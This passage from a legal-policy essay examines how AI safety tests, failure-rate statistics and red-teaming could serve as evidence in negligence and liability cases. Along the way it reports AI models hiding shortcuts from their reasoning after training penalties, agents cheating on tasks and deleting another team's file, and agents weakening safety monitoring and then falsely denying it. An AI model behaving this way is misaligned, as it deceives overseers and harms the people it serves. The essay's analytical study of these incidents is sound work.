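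Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

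Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. This was only one small run, and the effect might be larger or smaller in a frontier model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

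Anyone who judged that model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that the training had worked. A developer could make the same mistake in good faith and later show a court a chart of detected misbehaviour falling. The victim's lawyer would therefore need to ask how the developer detected misbehaviour, and whether any of its training had rewarded the model for hiding it.

### Rates in tests and behaviour in use

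Until recently, most published figures on how models behave came from the companies that made them. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, as one agent did when it deleted another team's file.

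| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Chance could easily explain the gap between the top two, but not the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. The larger gap would help a victim who has to show that a safer design was possible. The maker of a model that cheats in half of its runs can't credibly claim that all agents behave like this. It could answer that its rivals' training methods are secret, or that its model is much cheaper, and a court would have to weigh either argument.

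The rates also bear on causation. Suppose an agent with a rate of 62.8 per cent causes damage by cheating, and the victim argues that a design as good as Claude Fable 5.2, whose rate is 4.1 per cent, would have avoided it. If both rates held in real use, the chance that the better design would have prevented the damage is roughly 93 per cent (1 − 4.1/62.8), well above the more-likely-than-not threshold. For an agent with a rate of 8.0 per cent, the chance is about 49 per cent, and the victim would narrowly lose.

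Agents probably cheat less often in real use than in Gray Swan's scenarios, which contain temptations that most real tasks lack. But companies run agents on an enormous scale. An agent that handled a million tasks a day and cheated on only one in 10,000 would still cheat 100 times a day.

Records of what agents do outside such tests are starting to accumulate. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News reports that four days later the company described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

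The 19 cases are not enough to conclude that the tests are worthless, even though OpenAI is at the top of Gray Swan's table. Most of the cases predate the models in the table, which came out in November, and the newer models may be better. The cases also can't be converted into a rate of misbehaviour, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out in those months, how hard the company looked for misbehaviour, or what it left out. A rival with no published cases may have safer agents, or may not have looked for misbehaviour.

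Searching thoroughly for serious incidents takes a lot of work. Anthropic found its models' first three intrusions by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so four incidents in 481 million is weak evidence of how often a model would do so if it had the opportunity.

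Behaviour tests gave some warning of these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them, and the one at AISI, to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. Its tests had therefore identified the kind of behaviour, but not when or how often it would cause trouble. A victim could still cite the system cards to show that the accident was foreseeable.

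### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most ambitious use of behaviour tests so far is Anthropic's argument, in its August 2026 risk report, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe of their own accord. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

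Anthropic supports its argument with three claims. It contends that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would limit the harm they could do in secret even if they were inclined to. It also considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company having noticed, partly because its alignment assessment found no such misalignment. It expects monitoring and other safeguards to stop much of the harm that a misaligned model might attempt.

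In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

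The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Relying on a company's own account would more likely make reviewers too generous than too harsh, so their doubts deserve to be taken seriously.

A safety argument based on limited capability holds only until models improve. It also doesn't help a developer defend against liability claims for smaller harms. A model far too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be able to wipe a customer's database. To defend against a claim for that damage, the developer would have to rely on the behaviour tests and alignment training that METR found less convincing.

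### How mature behaviour tests and alignment training are

Behaviour tests measure concrete acts well, such as whether an agent deleted a file. They are much less dependable for deception or scheming, where the tester has to infer the model's reasoning and goals. Evaluation awareness affects both kinds of test and makes it hard to tell whether alignment training has changed a model's behaviour in general or only in tests.

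Other researchers can repeat some of this work. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so anyone with a suitable chip can check whether their methods reduce sycophancy in the same small models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders have to take more on trust. Outsiders can't repeat a frontier developer's alignment training without its models and data.

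Error rates are partly known. AISI measured how often its automated monitor missed cheating by testing it on examples staff had found by hand, and it treats its published rates as minimums. This check can't reveal any kinds of cheating that both staff and the monitor miss. Separately, when a test finds few or no failures, there is still statistical uncertainty about how low the true failure rate could be.

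The tests are better at identifying a type of misbehaviour than at predicting how often it will happen. Training results have the same weakness. The fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent in the OpenAI and Apollo study held up on unfamiliar tests, but nobody has shown a similar fall in accidents among customers.

Practitioners agree that models need to be tested for cheating and deception, but on little else. NIST has called on evaluators to develop and standardise ways to detect and prevent cheating. For now, AISI counts any step outside the rules of a hacking exercise, while Gray Swan looks for harmful shortcuts in office work. The same model could do well on one test and badly on the other, which would give each side in a lawsuit a credible result to cite.

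## How reliable a test must be for each kind of liability

A model can pass every test and still fail in use, because the failure may be too rare for the tests to catch. How much this matters depends on the legal question. A rough measurement may be enough to decide whether a developer should have bought a cheap filter, but no feasible number of tests could show that a model will never cause a catastrophe.

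### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs a model through n test conversations and nothing goes wrong. If the model fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

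(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way of certifying AI systems that learn by trial and error, uses the exact formula, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at this confidence level. The two give almost identical results once n reaches about a hundred.

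| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A model that passes 10,000 trials may fail far less often than the bound of 3 in 10,000, or never, so the bound is not an estimate of its failure rate. The true rate can also be above the bound, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, warns that legal frameworks have to allow for this.

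One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a developer that wanted to show a rate below 3 in 10,000 would need about 16,000 trials, instead of the 10,000 needed with no failures.

A test of manageable size can detect common failures. Kaur calculates that if a model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. Failures that are rare per use but frequent in total are harder to detect. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that people use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

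### How other industries handle rare failures

Aviation has the best-known reliability target. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners, a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit is looser for less serious failures, so one that might kill or seriously injure a few people may be about a hundred times as likely.

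Manufacturers demonstrate this mainly by analysing the aircraft's design, rather than by flying it for billions of hours. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that seems, and to design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic. They add backups, keep systems separate so that one can't bring down another, and give the crew warnings. Engineers then calculate the chance of several failures coinciding, but only to supplement their judgement of the design. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can use development assurance, which includes checking that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them.

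Such calculations are hard to apply to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a program would have to be tested to show a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

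Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they are found and project the improvement forward, but for six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are unrelated, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would by chance.

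AI safeguards have the same weakness. If a filter and the model's own refusals each miss 1 per cent of harmful requests, together they will miss 1 in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. A disguise that gets a request past the filter may well get it past the model too.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries and ordinary crashes are more frequent, so the same test for them would take only a few million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles,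 or about 400 years with the same fleet.

By June 2026 Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles in service without a human driver. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 3 instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of those miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. This is strong evidence, although Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. But it comes from cars already carrying paying passengers, so nobody had it when the first ones went into service. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence, to decide whether its system is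 ready.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because thousands of copies of a model can answer prompts at once. If a short conversation cost a tenth of a cent, three billion of them would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer could afford. Grading the answers would be much harder. The automated graders in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, three billion harmless answers would produce 69 million false alarms for someone to check. Agents are even harder to test in such numbers because a single task may take them hours.

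### Why AI tests count for less than their size

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and AI test questions often aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this made the uncertainty in the score 3.05 times as large as the usual formula gives. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

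Safety tests can have the same problem. A set of 10,000 prompts may consist of 100 basic requests, each reworded in 100 ways. In the worst case, the set provides only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, so a run with no failures bounds the failure rate at 3 per cent, not 0.03 per cent. Miller's correction relies on differences between scores, so it cannot detect this when every score is the same, and someone has to check how the testers wrote the prompts.

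Testers can also ask the same question many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used 90 prompts to collect 9,000 answers from each model. Repetition is a good way to find prompts that only occasionally produce an unsafe answer, and it can reveal large differences between models with similar benchmark scores. But testers learn little from a hundred answers to one prompt about the prompts that nobody tried. NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across all similar questions. A court will nearly always need to know the accuracy across all similar questions, because the harm in the case will have occurred outside the benchmark.

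NIST has published a statistical method for estimating that broader accuracy, which it tried on 22 frontier models. However, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, the agency wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". *evalci* (2026) presents free software that calculates these error margins using statistical routines that are all decades old, so the mathematics is not what is delaying consistent practices.

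Attackers cause a more serious problem because they don't pick their prompts at random. Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. A developer who tested a million random prompts would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. But once somebody posts the phrasing online, every criminal who reads the post can use it, and the failure rate among those criminals may be close to 100 per cent. A failure rate measured on random prompts can therefore quickly become irrelevant to misuse, which is another reason to measure the effort an attacker needs instead.

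Even without attackers, test conditions differ from real use. Models may recognise a test, and customers connect them to tools that the testers never tried. Researchers at Princeton University, who tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, told NIST that their results were consistent with a growing number of field reports that agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks. Grading errors also raise the upper bound on the failure rate. If graders miss 24 per cent of failures, as FAR.AI's graders did with successful attacks, the failure rate could still be as high as 3.9 in 10,000 after 10,000 trials with no recorded failures.

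### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Since developers cannot test at the scale of real use, some researchers try to forecast rare failures from more common ones. The main attempt is by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Their method relies on the fact that a prompt that nearly always gets a harmless answer still has a small chance of getting a harmful one.

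The developer first measures that chance for each prompt in a test set, by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. Most prompts will have almost no chance of working, so the danger is mostly in the few worst ones. Let Q(n) be the chance of a harmful answer from the worst prompt in a typical set of n. Jones and colleagues found that Q(n) tends to grow with n in a regular way:

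−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The developer works out C and k from the ten worst prompts in the test, then applies the formula to a much larger n. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.01 per cent chance of working and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.2 per cent chance, the formula predicts about 1.5 per cent for the worst in 10,000 and 6 per cent for the worst in 100,000. The developer would learn that a dangerous prompt probably exists without having found it.

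Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the single worst prompt, over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method.

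Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is narrower than what a criminal wants. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the forecasts were right in 75 per cent of cases about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. Jones and colleagues assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

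Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test data, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold jump. They think the method could reach such scales with only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli's work gives reason to doubt this. They argued that an experiment can show that a reliability model is wrong within the range tested, but cannot show that it stays right far outside that range.

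Newer methods can estimate the rates of rarer failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that partly reverses the effect of a model's safety training so that failures become common enough to count, then calculates how often they would happen with the training intact. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000 in versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, while direct testing could need hundreds of thousands of answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the testing budget to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

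These are real improvements, but a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 10,000 failures a day for a system used a billion times a day. Researchers also have to decide how to judge estimates of failure rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise an underestimate more heavily than an overestimate of the same size, which suits safety work.

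### Negligence: enough to compare precautions

In a negligence case, the court usually needs only a rough estimate of how much harm a particular precaution would have prevented, not the exact failure rate. For common harms, a modest test can provide that estimate.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to get a model's help with fraud, and each success costs the victims $10,000. The developer runs 1,000 test attempts without an extra filter and 1,000 with it, and 30 and 10 succeed, respectively. The filter cuts the success rate by 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.2, so it would prevent between 8 and 32 frauds a year, worth $80,000 to $320,000. A reasonable developer would buy the filter at $50,000 a year but may do without it at $1 million. The court would need a better test only if the filter cost between $80,000 and $320,000 a year. Using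 the same prompts with and without the filter, and comparing the results prompt by prompt as Miller recommends, would usually narrow that range.

Rare disasters are much harder to test for. In the earlier example, a 50-million-dollar delay was worthwhile if it cut the probability of a 10-billion-dollar disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. Assume, generously, that each trial reproduces a whole release, including everything users and criminals would do with the model, and that the delay would remove the risk entirely. After 100 clean trials, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent. The delay could then be worth anything from nothing to 300 million dollars, so the trials do not settle whether to delay. After 600 clean trials, the risk is at most 0.5 per cent and the delay is worth no more than it costs, so the developer may release.

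A delay that would remove only half the risk is worth less, so 300 clean trials would be enough to justify skipping it. The assumption about the trials matters far more. A real test is usually one conversation or one task, but a single success among many attempts may be enough to cause a disaster. If 1,000 criminals each tried once, a total risk of 0.5 per cent would mean a risk of about 5 in a million per attempt. The developer would then need about 600,000 clean trials, each as skilful as the criminals' attempts.

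If the probability of harm is uncertain, the natural figure to use in the Hand formula is an average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is, rather than an upper bound. Suppose experts think there is an 80 per cent chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 3 per cent. The average is 0.68 per cent, so the developer should delay, even though the delay will probably achieve very little.

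Now suppose the developer runs 100 whole-release trials and all are clean. If the risk were 3 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so the experts should lower the probability they give to that risk from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. The average risk falls to about 0.14 per cent, and the developer may release. The 100 trials were enough only in combination with the experts' other evidence. They would still have been worth running at almost any plausible price, so a developer that skipped them might be negligent for that reason alone.

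The weakness of this approach is that its result depends on what the expert believed before the tests. An expert who began 90 per cent confident in the higher risk would still be about 32 per cent confident after the same clean trials, and would recommend the delay. When tests are small, a dispute about the Hand formula can therefore become a dispute about the experts' prior beliefs. Larger tests reduce the disagreement, but for rare disasters a large enough test may be too expensive.

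Europe's development-risk defence would require far more testing, because it fails if anyone could have discovered the defect. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has a 90 per cent chance of missing the defect, and may well have taken reasonable care. But testing 300,000 conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, so the defence would probably fail.

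### Strict liability: an estimate of the expected loss

Under strict liability, test results matter mainly outside court. The developer uses them to decide which precautions are worth buying and how much money or insurance to set aside, and its insurer uses them to set a price. Both need an estimate of the expected loss:

expected loss = failure rate × number of uses × average loss per failure

An error in the estimated failure rate produces a proportional error in the expected loss. If a model handles a billion tasks a year and each failure costs $500, a failure rate of 1 in a million means an expected loss of $500,000 a year, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 means $5 million. Forecasts by Jones and colleagues were usually accurate to within a factor of ten, which is not precise enough to distinguish these two rates. But for harms this common, the developer can correct its estimate as claims come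 in, much as Waymo's crash record became informative after years of driving.

Claims records do not help insurers or developers estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the annual chance of a $10 billion loss is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected annual loss is between $1 million and $100 million. An insurer could base its premium on the higher figure, but careful developers might then find cover too expensive. A developer that believes the lower figure when the higher one is true will spend too little on safety, even if it is strictly liable.

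Losses from AI can also arrive together, because a new jailbreak or a faulty update may affect every customer of a model at once. A car insurer, by contrast, can rely on most of its customers not crashing on the same day. An insurer covering AI therefore needs to estimate its losses in the worst plausible year as well as the average one, but ordinary failure-rate tests do not measure how failures cluster.

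### Safe harbours: telling safe developers from unsafe ones

A safe harbour that depends on a test needs the test to make few mistakes in either direction. If unsafe developers pass, they gain undeserved protection and their victims may go uncompensated. If safe developers often fail, they have less reason to take part. Engineers call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk.

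Suppose a legislature considers a model safe if it fails in 0.1 per cent of trials and unsafe if it fails in 1 per cent, and protects any developer whose model gets through 300 trials without a failure. Only 5 per cent of unsafe models would pass, but 26 per cent of safe ones would be rejected by chance. A longer test that allows some failures makes both errors much rarer. With 2,000 trials and up to 8 failures allowed, nearly every safe model would pass and only about 1 in 500 unsafe ones would.

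The rules for taking the test matter as much as its length. If the developer of an unsafe model could take the 300-trial test 20 times with fresh questions and submit only its best result, it would have a 63 per cent chance of passing. Training on the questions would improve its chances further. A legislature would need to make developers report every attempt, and someone would have to keep the questions secret.

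The choice of statistical formula can also affect how many trials a developer needs. *Bounding the Black Box* bases its certificates on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for a wide range of data but very cautious. To certify a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 15,000 trials without a failure under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 299 under the exact formula. The paper acknowledges that this caution could lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. A statute that required "95 per cent confidence" without naming a formula would invite disputes over which one applied.

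These calculations assume that failing the test is related to causing harm. A developer whose model rarely fails on well-known jailbreaks may be careful, or may have trained the model on those jailbreaks and little else. A longer test would measure the failure rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### Ruling out a catastrophe

No tort rule requires a developer to prove that its model will never cause a catastrophe. Such proof is more likely to become an issue when a licensing official demands it, or when a company faces a deception claim after telling the public that its model is safe.

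Testing alone cannot show that a widely used model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose any one of a billion daily uses could trigger a catastrophe, and the developer wants to show that the chance of one in the next year is below 1 per cent. The failure rate per use would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion. Showing this would take roughly 110 trillion trials without a failure. The true requirement is lower because only a small share of uses could realistically lead to disaster, but even if that share were one in a million, the developer would still need about 110 million failure-free trials of dangerous uses.

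For agents, researchers can try to break a catastrophe into steps and measure each one, as aviation engineers do with combinations of failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates that bound an agent's chance of completing a multi-step task in a limited number of attempts. According to the paper, these certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and changing the assumptions can substantially change the result. For instance, an agent that has completed one step of an attack may have learned something that makes the next step easier.

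The more promising arguments do not depend on counting failures. One is that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, which, if true, holds however many people use it. METR's reviewers relied on this argument most in judging Anthropic's models.

Containment is closer to what aircraft designers do. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't attack other companies' systems over the internet, whatever it tries, and an engineer can check that the computer is disconnected. Containment still needs a second barrier, because a configuration error connected Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests to real computers. Containment is also hard to sell, because many customers want agents that can use the internet.

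## How courts can use test results as evidence

Suppose a criminal with little skill gets past a chatbot's safeguards and has it write malicious software. The software shuts off refrigeration at a cold-storage warehouse, spoiling $4 million of frozen food. Nobody can find the criminal, so the warehouse's owner sues the chatbot's developer for negligence in an American federal court.

Before release, the developer had run the model once on each of 200 hacking tasks. The model succeeded at 6 per cent of them, and the developer concluded that it would be little use to a criminal. The developer also tried 500 known jailbreaks on its safeguards and blocked the four that worked. It did not pay experts to attack the safeguards adaptively, which would have cost $150,000. The owner argues that a reasonable developer would have done so.

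### Whether the jury hears the evidence

Each side needs an expert to explain the tests, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear that expert. Federal judges follow the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). In that case, two children and their parents blamed the children's serious birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. Eight experts supported them with animal studies, chemical comparisons and new analyses of old data. The lower courts refused to consider this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods, a requirement from a 1923 ruling on a crude lie detector.

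The Supreme Court replaced that requirement with a more flexible one. A judge now considers whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and how widely experts in the field accept it. No single factor is decisive. The families still lost when the case went back to the lower court.

The developer's capability evaluation does reasonably well on the first factor, because another team could run the same 200 tasks. Peer review is harder, because developers often keep their tasks secret and publishing them could spoil the test. The error rate is the biggest weakness. Because of chance alone, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 per cent, and that range doesn't account for the possibility that the testers did a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities. No standard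 specifies how many attempts they should have made. Experts accept capability testing in general, though many would object to trying each task only once.

The owner's expert obtains a copy of the model as it was at release, attacks it adaptively and finds a jailbreak in 30 hours. Anyone can check this result by running the same prompts, so it hardly matters that nobody knows how often such a team would miss a jailbreak. Published research describes the method, and practitioners widely accept red-teaming, though they have no common standard for it. Evidence of a successful attack is therefore easier to get admitted than evidence of a failed one, which favours plaintiffs.

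The evidence also has to fit the question. In the Supreme Court's example, the phases of the moon can show whether a night was dark, but not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night. The developer's evaluation would fit poorly if all 200 tasks were about websites and none about industrial equipment. The owner's report would fit poorly if its expert used a technique that nobody knew at the time of release.

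Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2023) has explicitly required the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. Some judges had been leaving that question to the jury. The committee behind the change worked on it for six years (Capra, 2024). The judge in the warehouse case would probably still admit both sets of results, since cross-examination is the usual way to challenge evidence that is valid but shaky. The judge might not let the developer's expert go further and tell the jury that the model was safe. Both experts could have more trouble in California's state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, because those courts still require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted.

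Some test records don't have to meet these requirements. For example, if a junior employee warned in an email that the filters looked weak, the email is evidence of what the developer knew, even if the employee's test was crude.

### More likely than not

The owner has to show that each element of its claim is more than 50 per cent likely. A jury that thinks it 60 per cent likely that better safeguards would have stopped the criminal can therefore find for the owner on that point. Scientists usually want stronger evidence before they announce a finding, and many call a result significant only if chance would produce one like it less than 5 per cent of the time. But a court has to reach a verdict on the evidence available.

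This lower standard doesn't help a plaintiff whose evidence shows only a small effect. In the trial of 153 novices, the pooled analysis suggested that AI made success at a typical laboratory task about 1.4 times as likely. If that figure is right, about 10 of every 14 novices who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without it. A person harmed by one of these novices could show only a 29 per cent chance that AI made the difference (1 − 1/1.4), and would lose even if a bigger trial confirmed the figure. A plaintiff relying on statistics alone must show that AI at least doubled the chance of success.

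### The tugs without radios

The developer will argue that most of its rivals would have done no more testing than it did. Industry custom is good evidence of reasonable care, because people in a trade usually know its risks, but it is not conclusive. The leading case on this point is *The T.J. Hooper*, another Learned Hand opinion about sunken barges.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey the next day, and lost two of the barges. Radio warnings would have given them reason to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one towing company supplied radios to its tugs. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932), writing for the Second Circuit, nevertheless upheld the finding that the tugs were unfit for the voyage. A suitable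 receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand wrote that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight. A court deciding what is reasonable can look at a document such as NIST's risk framework even if few companies follow it.

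Among frontier developers, red-teaming and testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before a major release are probably common enough to count as industry custom. That custom doesn't extend to how the tests are done, because the companies have no agreed method or passing score. A developer that skipped cyberattack tests altogether would therefore have difficulty defending the omission, while one that ran them badly could reasonably argue that there was no agreed way to run them well.

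Hand's reasoning works best for precautions that are cheap, available and effective. Publicly described filters that rivals already use are much like the radios in The T.J. Hooper, but a laboratory trial that takes months is not. Adaptive red-teaming is somewhere in between, though at $150,000 it looks affordable. If criminals using the model would do $20 million of damage a year and the testing would prevent 5 per cent of it, it would save $1 million a year.

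Choi suggests giving custom more weight. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customary practices of their profession, and accept a minority school of thought. Choi thinks this may suit AI because methods are changing fast and nobody agrees on the best ones. Experts would have to testify about what developers do, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. But in the warehouse case, the developer might escape liability by showing that a respectable minority of its rivals also relied on lists of known jailbreaks, even though researchers have shown that such lists prove little.

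### A developer's own safety framework

Suppose the developer's safety framework promised expert red-teaming before every major release, and managers avoided it by calling this release a minor update. American courts often let a jury consider that a company broke its own rules, but they don't usually treat the breach as negligence in itself. If they did, a company that promised more than reasonable care could be worse off than one that promised nothing. The owner could still use the promise as evidence that the developer considered the precaution worthwhile and could afford it.

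Statutes may strengthen this argument. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and breaking a safety law can sometimes count as negligence without further proof. Courts have not decided whether this applies to SB 53. Ramakrishnan would also use developers' public commitments to extend their duty of care to harms that negligence law usually doesn't cover, such as money lost when an AI agent defrauds someone. This would stretch the law, because the victims probably never read the commitments or relied on them.

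Developers cite their testing too. In its answer to the *Raine* suit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and pointed to its published scorecard. The parents allege that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended such a case by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. Each developer instead said that it had taken reasonable precautions, so juries are likely to hear a lot about how good the tests were.

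### Whether the missing test would have mattered

Even if the jury decides that the developer should have paid for adaptive red-teaming, the owner has to prove that the omission caused the loss. Suppose its expert gives these estimates:

- a 70 per cent chance that the red team would have found this jailbreak or one like it
- if so, an 80 per cent chance that the developer would have fixed it in time and the fix would have held
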